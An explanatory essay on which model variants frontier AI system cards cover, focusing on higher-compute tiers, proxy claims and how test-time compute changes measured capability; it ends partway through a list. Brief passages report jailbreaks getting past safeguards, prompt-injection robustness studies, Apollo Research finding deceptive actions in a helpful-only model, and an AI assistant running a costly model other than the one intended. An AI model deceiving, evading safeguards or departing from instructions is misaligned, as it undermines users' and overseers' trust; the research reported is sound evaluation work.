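# What a frontier AI system card should cover: higher-compute tiers, unreleased models and comparison models

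## What a system card is and which variants it might cover

A system card is a public report by an AI developer about a model or product it is releasing. It describes how the developer tested the system, what the system can do, what harm it could cause or help someone cause, and which safeguards are meant to prevent that harm. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card", while Google calls its version a model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed more than fifty in late November 2026.

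Developers usually title a system card with the name of one model or model family, but they may also have variants, meaning closely related models, versions or settings. A developer may sell the same model in a slower, more expensive setting that does better on hard problems, offer smaller versions, release an update some weeks later, and use a stronger model internally that customers can't buy. Readers often have to work out from the small print whether the published results apply to a given variant.

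### What a card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) is a fairly typical example. The first half mostly covers everyday conduct: how often the models produce content that OpenAI forbids, flatter the user, invent facts, misreport what they have done, or comply with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The card then covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research, followed by the safeguards against biological misuse and the results of attempts to break them.

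Outsiders did much of the testing. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. It also publishes findings from Microsoft's red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), the evaluation groups METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Pattern Labs, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

A system card can change after publication. On 24 April 2026, more than eight months after publishing the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI added a section on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

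### From model cards to system cards

The idea predates today's chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written for a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each machine learning model they release. Most of the group worked at Google, and their main concern was bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and buyers could learn very little about such weaknesses from the documentation. Model cards were meant to address this by breaking down test results by group (sex, age, skin type) and by conditions of use. The paper's two sample cards describe a model that detects smiles in photographs and another that flags toxic comments.

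Mitchell and colleagues gave the card nine sections, which cover model details, intended use, conditions that may affect performance, the choice of measures, test data, training data, results, ethical questions, and any remaining warnings or advice. A few of these touch on variants. Under model details, the developer gives the version and explains how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can match known bugs to the right version. Under intended use, the developer names other technology that people might confuse with the model. Still, each card describes one trained model, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend cards only for models that developers release.

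Model cards were meant for engineers who build on the model, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, policymakers, and people affected by the model's outputs, who might use the card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays the concern that this kind of documentation may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. These readers also need information about different variants. Someone building an app on the cheapest version needs that version's error rates, while an official worried about bioweapons needs to know about the most capable version anyone can obtain.

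Model cards became widespread. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them and found that a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the model.

The term "system card" came from a different complaint, that models rarely work alone. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta argued that a model card leaves out what happens when several models and other technologies act together. For example, the same image classifier might help one system remove harmful posts and help another pick posts that a person will enjoy. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to an earlier system card for the image generator DALL·E 2.

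In March 2023, OpenAI extended the term "system card" to a large language model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote, and explains there that it often takes "the system level of analysis", where the system includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The subject of these documents had moved from a trained model towards a service that people can sign up for.

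*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Mitchell and colleagues had allowed for trade secrets and accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data, but they still expected basic facts about what kind of model it was and how the developer had trained it. The GPT-4 documents explain a good deal about how the product behaves but rather little about how it works. If outsiders don't know how two versions of a model differ, they can hardly judge whether results for one apply to the other, and they have to take the developer's word for it.

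The GPT-4 system card includes an early scope statement, the passage in which a developer says which variants its results apply to and why. It places image capabilities and custom fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) "explicitly out of scope", without giving a reason in that sentence. OpenAI analysed two versions: GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had minimal safety mitigations, and GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public. For most of the risks, it described the behaviour of GPT-4-early, because that version shows what the model does with few restrictions. It left out the base model, the raw product of the first stage of training, because the expert testers had found it too hard to use.

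### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Since GPT-4, the large developers have written safety frameworks, which are internal policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. These frameworks shape the parts of a system card that cover dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

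OpenAI issued the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, and summarises the test results in its model cards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches Critical if, with the right tools and access, it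 can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its model Astra as the first at that level. These definitions may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on the way.

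Leaving a variant out of a system card matters more when a capability threshold is close. The standard model may sit just below the threshold while a slightly stronger variant sits above it and requires different safeguards. The Critical level can also apply to a model that has no release date and therefore no card. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", which ties disclosure to release. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still unreleased, and told the public in a blog post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

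### Weights, settings and products

A developer can use one model name for three different things. The first is the trained weights, the numbers that training sets and that make up the model itself. The second is the weights in a given setting, which includes how long the model may think, how many attempts it gets and what scaffold it runs in. A scaffold is software around a model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools or selects among its answers. The third is the whole product, including its web browsing, its filters and the staff who ban abusive accounts.

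A model's settings alone can change its score on a benchmark. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 advertised a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults, from a run at medium verbosity. OpenAI also used this benchmark in its tests for dangerous capabilities, but ran those tests at the highest verbosity the model had been trained to use. That was higher than any setting then offered in its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model). OpenAI had to add a note to the system card to explain why the two scores might differ.

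The gap between a model's weights and the product built on them is wider. When OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking, the family's main reasoning model, on a set of hard biology prompts, training alone produced a safe answer 92.1% of the time. The product adds two more safeguards. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology, and a second model then reads the draft answer and can block it. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals but were flagged by the monitor. One jailbreak got past every safeguard, and OpenAI was still patching it when the card came out. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the added safeguards, so a good result for the product is weak evidence about the safety of the weights in other hands. A poor result for the weights may also overstate the product's danger to the public.

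### The GPT-5 family

GPT-5, for example, is one name for several models. OpenAI describes a "unified system" in which a fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions and gpt-5-thinking handles harder ones. A router chooses between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model takes over. Developers can also use an even smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-nano.

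The last member, gpt-5-thinking-pro, has the same weights as gpt-5-thinking but uses more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. Specifically, it uses parallel test-time compute, running several lines of reasoning on one question and selecting or combining the results. This makes it a higher-compute tier, a product that uses more test-time compute per answer than the standard one.

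OpenAI treats these members very unevenly in the card:

| Member | What it is | Where OpenAI reports on it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model for most questions | Body |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model for harder questions | Body |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model | Appendix for the standard safety tests; body for health, factual accuracy, cyberattack, coding and biological safeguards |
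| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model, for developers | Appendix; body for factual accuracy |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller fast model | Appendix |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute | By inference from gpt-5-thinking, except in biology |
| Router | Software that picks the model | Description only |

The appendix gives only four sets of results for the three small models. Two cover requests for forbidden content, one covers jailbreaks, and one covers forbidden requests that combine text with an image. The table on sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) leaves out all three models, although a user who has reached the usage limit may be talking to one of them.

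OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". This is a proxy claim, meaning that the developer treats safety results for one variant as good enough evidence about another it did not test. OpenAI made an exception for biology, because gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold there and parallel compute can raise some scores.

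One result in the card suggests that small models need as much attention as large ones. OpenAI's cyber range tests whether a model can break into an emulated network, with five scenarios and 30 trials of each. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the scenarios, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them twice. With hints, the mini model became the first OpenAI model to solve a harder scenario built around an online shop. OpenAI says this is likely because the mini model tends to work at greater length. Neither model met the High threshold for cybersecurity, so the difference did not affect their classification, but a card that covered only the larger model would have understated what the model family could do.

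The router decides which model a person gets, and the models differ a good deal. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations about health, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-main scored 25.5%. The quality of the health advice people get must therefore depend partly on how well the router sorts their questions. OpenAI gives no results for this sorting, and it keeps retraining the router on signals such as when users switch models.

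### The kinds of variant

The GPT-5 family does not exhaust the possibilities. Eight kinds of variant come up in developers' own documents:

- A higher-compute tier. Google sells one as Deep Think, and Google DeepMind lists a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, with the date 1 August 2025.
- A smaller sibling. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lighter version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, got its own card in July 2026.
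- An update. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash carries the date 19 May 2026, and by 2 September the company had published cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash as well.
- A product built on a model. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software tools, has a system card of its own. GPT-5 uses the same biological filters as that product, and OpenAI did not test them again; it reprinted the earlier results.
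- A version with other safeguards. OpenAI planned a less restricted gpt-5-thinking for vetted life-science customers, one that would answer sensitive research questions in detail and still block help with weapons. A helpful-only version, which the developer trains to refuse little or nothing so as to measure what the model can do, belongs here too. Apollo Research found deceptive actions in 28% of its test runs with the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking, against roughly 4% with the ordinary one.
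- A test checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, and the one that testers receive may differ from the one that the public gets. SecureBio's results carry the labels "July 13" for gpt-5-thinking and "July 26" for the helpful-only version, some weeks before the card appeared.
- An unreleased model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company has held back. An unreleased model may still be at work: OpenAI treats internal deployment, in which its employees use a model for practical tasks, as a stage of its own before release.
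- A comparison model, meaning another model whose scores stand beside the subject's in the tables. For gpt-5-thinking this is mostly OpenAI's earlier model o3, and SecureBio's table also includes xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI warns that its figures for models still in service come from their latest versions and may not match those it published at launch.

These kinds of variant overlap. The helpful-only gpt-5-thinking from 26 July is both a version with different safeguards and a checkpoint, and a smaller model in the same family can have its own updates and higher-compute settings. No developer could run every test on every combination, so every card lacks some results.

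Anyone who writes or relies on a system card needs to consider which variants it should cover and what justifies leaving one out. The GPT-5 card shows why these questions are separate. OpenAI skipped most of the tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro and gave a reason, which others can examine and perhaps refute. It also published no test of the router, but didn't explain why.

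## How extra computing power at answer time changes what a model can do

OpenAI's proxy claim for gpt-5-thinking-pro depends on what happens when the same weights get more computing power per answer. The model can use that power to reason for longer, or to attempt the question many times, with software picking an answer by vote or with a checker. A scaffold can also split the job into parts and call the model separately for each. Products often combine these methods. Researchers usually measure the computing power used in tokens, the short chunks of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes.

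### Longer reasoning

The simplest method is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, so that it can try another approach if the first fails. Experimenters can control the length directly. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) set a token budget for each answer. When the model reached the budget, their software inserted a marker that ends the reasoning and prompted the model for a final answer. If the model stopped reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

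Extra reasoning doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers theory-of-mind tasks, which test whether a model can work out what other people know or believe. On two benchmarks, ToMBench and ToMATO, raising the reasoning effort made no significant difference. On more complex questions, slow thinking hurt performance, so the hardest questions don't necessarily gain the most.

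### Many attempts and a checker

A model can also start afresh several times. Suppose it has probability p of getting a question right on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance that all k = 8 attempts fail is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so the chance of at least one success is about 94%. But a product normally has to return one answer, so something has to pick a right answer from the eight. A perfect checker would achieve the full 94%. If the checker finds a right answer only 60% of the time when there is one, the success rate drops to 0.6 × 94%, or about 57%. That is still nearly twice the single-attempt rate, but the gain over a single attempt is 27 points instead of 64.

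The gain also depends on the starting value of p. Eight attempts raise a 0.1% chance to about 0.8%, while a 95% chance can rise by at most five percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the same formula and warns that it is optimistic almost entirely because it assumes that attempts are independent and that a correct answer is always selected when there is one.

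"Coverage" is the share of questions for which at least one attempt is right, and it can be much higher than the accuracy a user would get. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on competition mathematics. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. When one answer had to be chosen, by voting or with a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), the method that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

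In a few subjects, there is a good way to check answers. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can put a formal proof through a proof assistant. Unfortunately, attempts to break into a computer are also easy to check, because the attacker can see whether they worked. A plan for a biology experiment is much harder to check without a laboratory, so selecting among several answers probably helps less there.

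Checkers also let some wrong answers through. Each further attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, so checker errors limit the gains from repeated sampling in the work that *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) reviews. A developer can spend some of the budget on better checking. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats budget allocation as a joint choice of how many attempts to draw, which models to draw them from, how often to call the checker and how strict to make it. Two tiers with the same total budget could therefore perform quite differently.

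### Voting, and why averages mislead

Where there is no checker, software can return the most common answer. On a two-way question with nine independent votes, the right answer wins if it gets at least five. The probability is the sum, for i from 5 to 9, of

C(9, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(9 − i)

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose which i votes are right. If the model is right 60% of the time, nine votes lift its accuracy to about 73%. If it is right 40% of the time, they lower its accuracy to about 27%. Voting makes the model more consistent, and it becomes more consistently wrong on any question where it leans towards the wrong answer.

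If half of a benchmark's questions are of the 60% kind and half are of the 40% kind, the average score is 50% with either one vote or nine. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that voting had no effect, although it changed the accuracy on every question.

Accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one vote, about 65% with three and about 63% with nine, and with very many it falls towards 50%. This happens because accuracy on the easy questions soon nears its limit, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Chen and colleagues described this in 2024, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites their result.

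Voting works better when there are more than two possible answers, because wrong answers tend to scatter. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, as attempts increase, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions where that answer is right. Bay and Yearick checked this on 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each by a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with nearly all the gain coming in the first 64 attempts. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, reached 88%, so on roughly four problems in ten the model produced the right answer but the vote selected a wrong one.

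These models are small, and today's leading models would score far higher on the same problems. But the mathematics doesn't depend on model size, and the gap reappears on a hard enough test.

### When attempts aren't independent

The coverage formula multiplies the chances of failure, which is correct only if failing once says nothing about whether the next attempt will fail. The easiest way to break this is to put a benchmark average in for p. Take three benchmarks, each with an average score of 30%:

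| How the 30% average arises | Coverage after 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| The model has a 30% chance on every question | 94% |
| It has a 50% chance on half the questions and 10% on the rest | 78% |
| It always solves three questions in ten and never solves the others | 30% |

On the last benchmark, a failed attempt fully predicts the outcome of the next one. Bay and Yearick prove that using an average for p in the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, and that actual coverage is lower whenever questions differ in difficulty.

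They also tested whether repeated attempts at one question depend on each other beyond sharing that question's difficulty. They compared five separate sessions with the same model and settings and found almost no such dependence. So the formula works well for this kind of sampling as long as each question has its own p. It works less well if the attempts share a beginning, such as a common plan, because they then tend to share its mistakes.

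Mixing several models doesn't guarantee independent votes either. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Bay and Yearick cite a test of nine different models acting as judges, whose errors had a correlation of about 0.39. By this formula, the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

### Scaffolds that divide the work

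On longer jobs, checking each step often works better than checking only the final result. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It then completes the whole job about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Running the whole job twice and keeping a successful run, if there is one, raises this to about 58%. If a scaffold can instead check each step and retry it once if it fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job about 90% of the time. This also uses less compute than running the whole job twice, because the scaffold repeats only the failed steps.

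This assumes that every step is checked perfectly, which is rare, and that the steps don't affect each other. But it explains why a scaffold can make a large difference without changing the weights, and why the difference is biggest on long tasks that give feedback along the way.

### Cyber tests at different budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the research on how budgets affect tests of dangerous capabilities. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, describes a joint experiment with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

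Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. A rise of that size could push a model past a capability threshold.

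At the 50-million limit, an average run cost AISI only around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, but the total cost grows because evaluators need many tasks and several repeats. AISI cautions that its samples are large enough to establish the trend but too small to give precise success rates.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, suggests a reason for the pattern. It reports that the tokens a model needs for a task grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

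A larger token budget can raise a model's measured ability considerably. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. For the leading models, this "time horizon" was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from it. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

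AISI still keeps the 2.5-million cap for its regular time-horizon series because, without it, the models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap is sensible for comparing models over time, but the resulting number is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could get a model to do.

Extra computing power may help defenders less than attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs by AI agents and worked out what each would have scored on a lower budget. On Cybench, a set of offensive security challenges, success rose with both money and tokens, but the size of the gain varied widely between models. On BOTS v1, where the agent investigates an attack from the defender's side, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. The agents often used the extra budget for more searches after they had missed the key piece of evidence.

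All of this concerns cyberattacks. For biology, the nearest evidence comes from a developer, in OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Budgets in other subjects

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the question beyond cyber tasks by testing six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same scaffold and attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. After each submission, the software reported whether the answer was correct in one condition and confirmed only that it had been saved in the other.

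The table below shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that evaluators typically use. It also compares one long run with ten shorter runs that have the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Typical and raised budget (tokens) | Gain in points | One long run / ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% / 65.3% |
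| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% / 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% / 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% / 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% / 78.4% |

The gains in software are small partly because of where evaluators already set the token limit. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, so most of the benefit came within the typical budget.

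HealthBench gave the clearest null result for longer runs, since a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. But scores on it rose the most with ten separate runs. The models could evidently give better answers, but a single run soon began to repeat itself. Whether a patient would benefit depends on having some way to pick the best of the ten answers. The 78.4% success rate assumes perfect picking and counts any answer above the median score as a success, which is a lower bar than a perfect answer.

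On FrontierMath, however, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, even with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, because each short run had too few tokens to make much progress. A commercial tier may avoid this by giving every attempt a full budget, but ten attempts would then use ten times as many tokens as one long run.

McFadyen and colleagues urge some caution. Their test included only 12 FrontierMath tasks, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. They used one simple scaffold, so a better one might produce larger gains. However, they counted a run as correct if any submission in it was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, which is closer to ordinary use, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

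On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit answers repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when they learned whether they were right and by 9.3 points when they didn't. People who ask a chatbot a hard question usually can't tell it whether its answer is right.

### Refusals and resistance to misuse

More capability would worry safety teams less if extra reasoning also made models better at refusing. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found some support for this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which tested the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning. Where the rule was clear, such as ignoring instructions inside a marked block of text, more reasoning often pushed the attacker's success rate towards zero.

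However, extra reasoning didn't steadily reduce attackers' success when they requested help with wrongdoing. They found wordings for which an answer didn't clearly break the policy, and even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. It makes sense that longer thinking helps a model apply a rule but doesn't help much when the rule is vague.

Wu and colleagues found a similar split in 12 open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. As the budget grew, the share of hidden instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusal rates for direct requests for harmful content changed little, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them at every budget.

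Their results reversed when they examined the reasoning itself. When they counted any unwanted content in the chain of thought as a failure, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to injection fell from about 90% at the smallest budget to below 20% at the largest. On harmful requests, the fall across models was 20% to 40%. They explain this with the coverage formula again. If each token carries a small chance of introducing unwanted content, a longer chain has more chances to do so. This may matter less in products that hide the reasoning from users, but a model that calls tools while it reasons can do damage before it writes a final answer.

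Refusal rates have room to rise or fall. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, which complied 21% of the time (17% fully, 4% partly). *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports small, mixed changes after adding an instruction to think step by step. That experiment mainly concerned needless refusals of harmless requests, so it is weaker evidence about misuse.

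The null results are mildly reassuring, but a small test can easily miss a rare failure. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand requests, a test with 200 prompts has about an 18% chance of catching it. A fixed list of prompts also doesn't test what happens when an attacker keeps rewording the request.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute improves robustness more in models that are already robust. A good result for a carefully defended model may therefore not carry over to a less restricted version of it, even if both use the same amount of compute.

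### A tier that nobody has tested

A developer that sells a tier which makes eight attempts and returns one of them can find a ceiling on the tier's score by testing only the standard model. The tier can't return a right answer that none of its attempts contains, so its score can't exceed the standard model's coverage over eight attempts, which is how often at least one of the eight is right. If coverage on a dangerous task stays low, the developer has a decent argument for relying on the standard model's results. If coverage is high, the tier's score depends on how well it selects among its attempts, and that has to be tested.

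Coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is fairly easy to estimate from ordinary test runs. If a model succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). One success in 20 runs is an average success rate of 5%, but it gives an estimated coverage of 40% for eight attempts, which is a good reason for a card to report more than the average.

A single-attempt score can't replace this measurement. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which examines models before and after a common kind of reasoning training, explains that success on one attempt and coverage over many attempts can move in opposite directions. A new model might therefore match its predecessor's single-attempt score but gain much more or much less from a higher-compute tier.

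The ceiling also fails if the tier combines pieces of several attempts, gives each attempt longer to reason, or uses a scaffold that retries individual steps. Such a tier can solve tasks that the standard model never solved in testing. A developer could try to extrapolate from runs that use less compute, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to predict success over many attempts from a limited number of samples. But the hardest tasks have tiny success rates, which are difficult to estimate from a few runs. AISI lists predicting high-budget performance as an open question. If the standard model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is best read as a lower bound.

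Refusals are harder to predict in a tier with parallel attempts, because Zaremba, Wu and their colleagues varied the reasoning behind a single answer, while such a tier also selects among several answers. If a model complies with a harmful request in 1% of attempts, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of eight attempts will produce a harmful answer. A vote would almost always discard that answer, but a checker that favors detailed, complete answers might select it over seven refusals.

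## The claim that a standard model's results also hold for its higher-compute tier

OpenAI has relied on some version of the proxy claim since it released o3-pro in 2025, but the wording and the amount of testing behind it have varied a lot between models.

### From o3-pro to GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI did not publish a separate system card for o3-pro. It said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details.

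Two commentators objected. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results were similar and it had other launches to prepare, it should just say so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noted that OpenAI's framework depends on test results. He said o3-pro's results were presumably different from o3's, and he wanted to see them on the charts.

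With GPT-5, OpenAI did give a reason. It said the standard model's results were "strong proxies" for those of the higher-compute tier, except in biology. OpenAI also classified gpt-5-thinking as High in biology with or without parallel compute, so the stricter safeguards applied to Pro customers regardless of how the tier scored.

The biology tests gave little sign that Pro was much more capable. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent scored highest on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, o3 on another and gpt-5-thinking on a third. The evidence in cybersecurity was weaker because OpenAI published no cyber range result for Pro, although it placed the whole GPT-5 series below High.

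After that, OpenAI seems to have stopped giving the explanation for a while. It released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, and two researchers who later looked for the model's safety results found none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out on 5 March, the day OpenAI released both GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more capable GPT-5.4 Pro, but its text doesn't mention Pro. Twelve days later, OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, with a long argument for why that smaller model doesn't reach High in biology.

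### The complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro

The two researchers found the gap by accident while working on a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. They meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, but their AI assistant ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which cost about $6,000. The scores were noticeably high, and the researchers could find no OpenAI figures to check them against.

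They went public in March 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without any public safety tests. They argued that it was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They also guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the leading model in dual-use biology (work that can serve medicine or weapons) for about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro itself posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters would catch dangerous requests. They were more worried about the precedent, and about researchers underestimating what the best systems could do.

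Their LAB-Bench run is weak evidence about the Pro setting. They reported a score of 78.3% on Fig-QA, the part of the benchmark about interpreting scientific figures, and compared it with a similar score by Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. To isolate the effect of the setting, they would have needed to compare their score with GPT-5.2 Thinking's on the same questions. Interpreting figures is also a very different task from making a weapon.

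Readers soon pointed them to OpenAI's earlier statements, and they corrected the post. It had presented the problem as new, but the problem went back at least to o3-pro, and other people had already complained about it. The post had also treated GPT-5.4 Pro as a separate model. They now thought it was probably a scaffold around GPT-5.4 Thinking, so "system" was a better word than "model".

Their main recommendation was still that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation should test such releases soon after they come out. OpenAI had thought it worth testing the Pro tier on biology for GPT-5, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had repeated that testing for GPT-5.4, or whether it should have.

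This seems right. The correction makes it much less likely that OpenAI had released weights it had never tested. But OpenAI still hadn't told readers of the GPT-5.4 card whether the results applied to Pro, so they had no proxy claim to examine.

### GPT-5.5 and later models

OpenAI made the claim again, more carefully, in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* of 23 April 2026. It "generally" treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This rule is better than the one for GPT-5 because it covers safeguards as well as nearness to a threshold, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it makes the judgement.

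OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduced three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with no Pro tier. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a new "max" reasoning effort, which gives Sol the most time to think. The system card reports many results as curves across effort levels, where earlier cards gave a single score. For a setting that only reasons for longer, a curve is better than a claim that the standard model's results also hold, because readers can see whether the score is still rising at the highest effort. A tier that selects among parallel attempts could still get scores that don't fall on the curve.

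OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. The next day, The Next Web (2026) reported that paid tiers would get a Pro version of Astra. The card's opening safety overview does not state whether the results hold for that version. OpenAI did add appendices later that month on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

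### The argument behind the claim

OpenAI makes the proxy claim in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it seems to need four premises:

1. The standard model and the higher-compute tier have the same weights.
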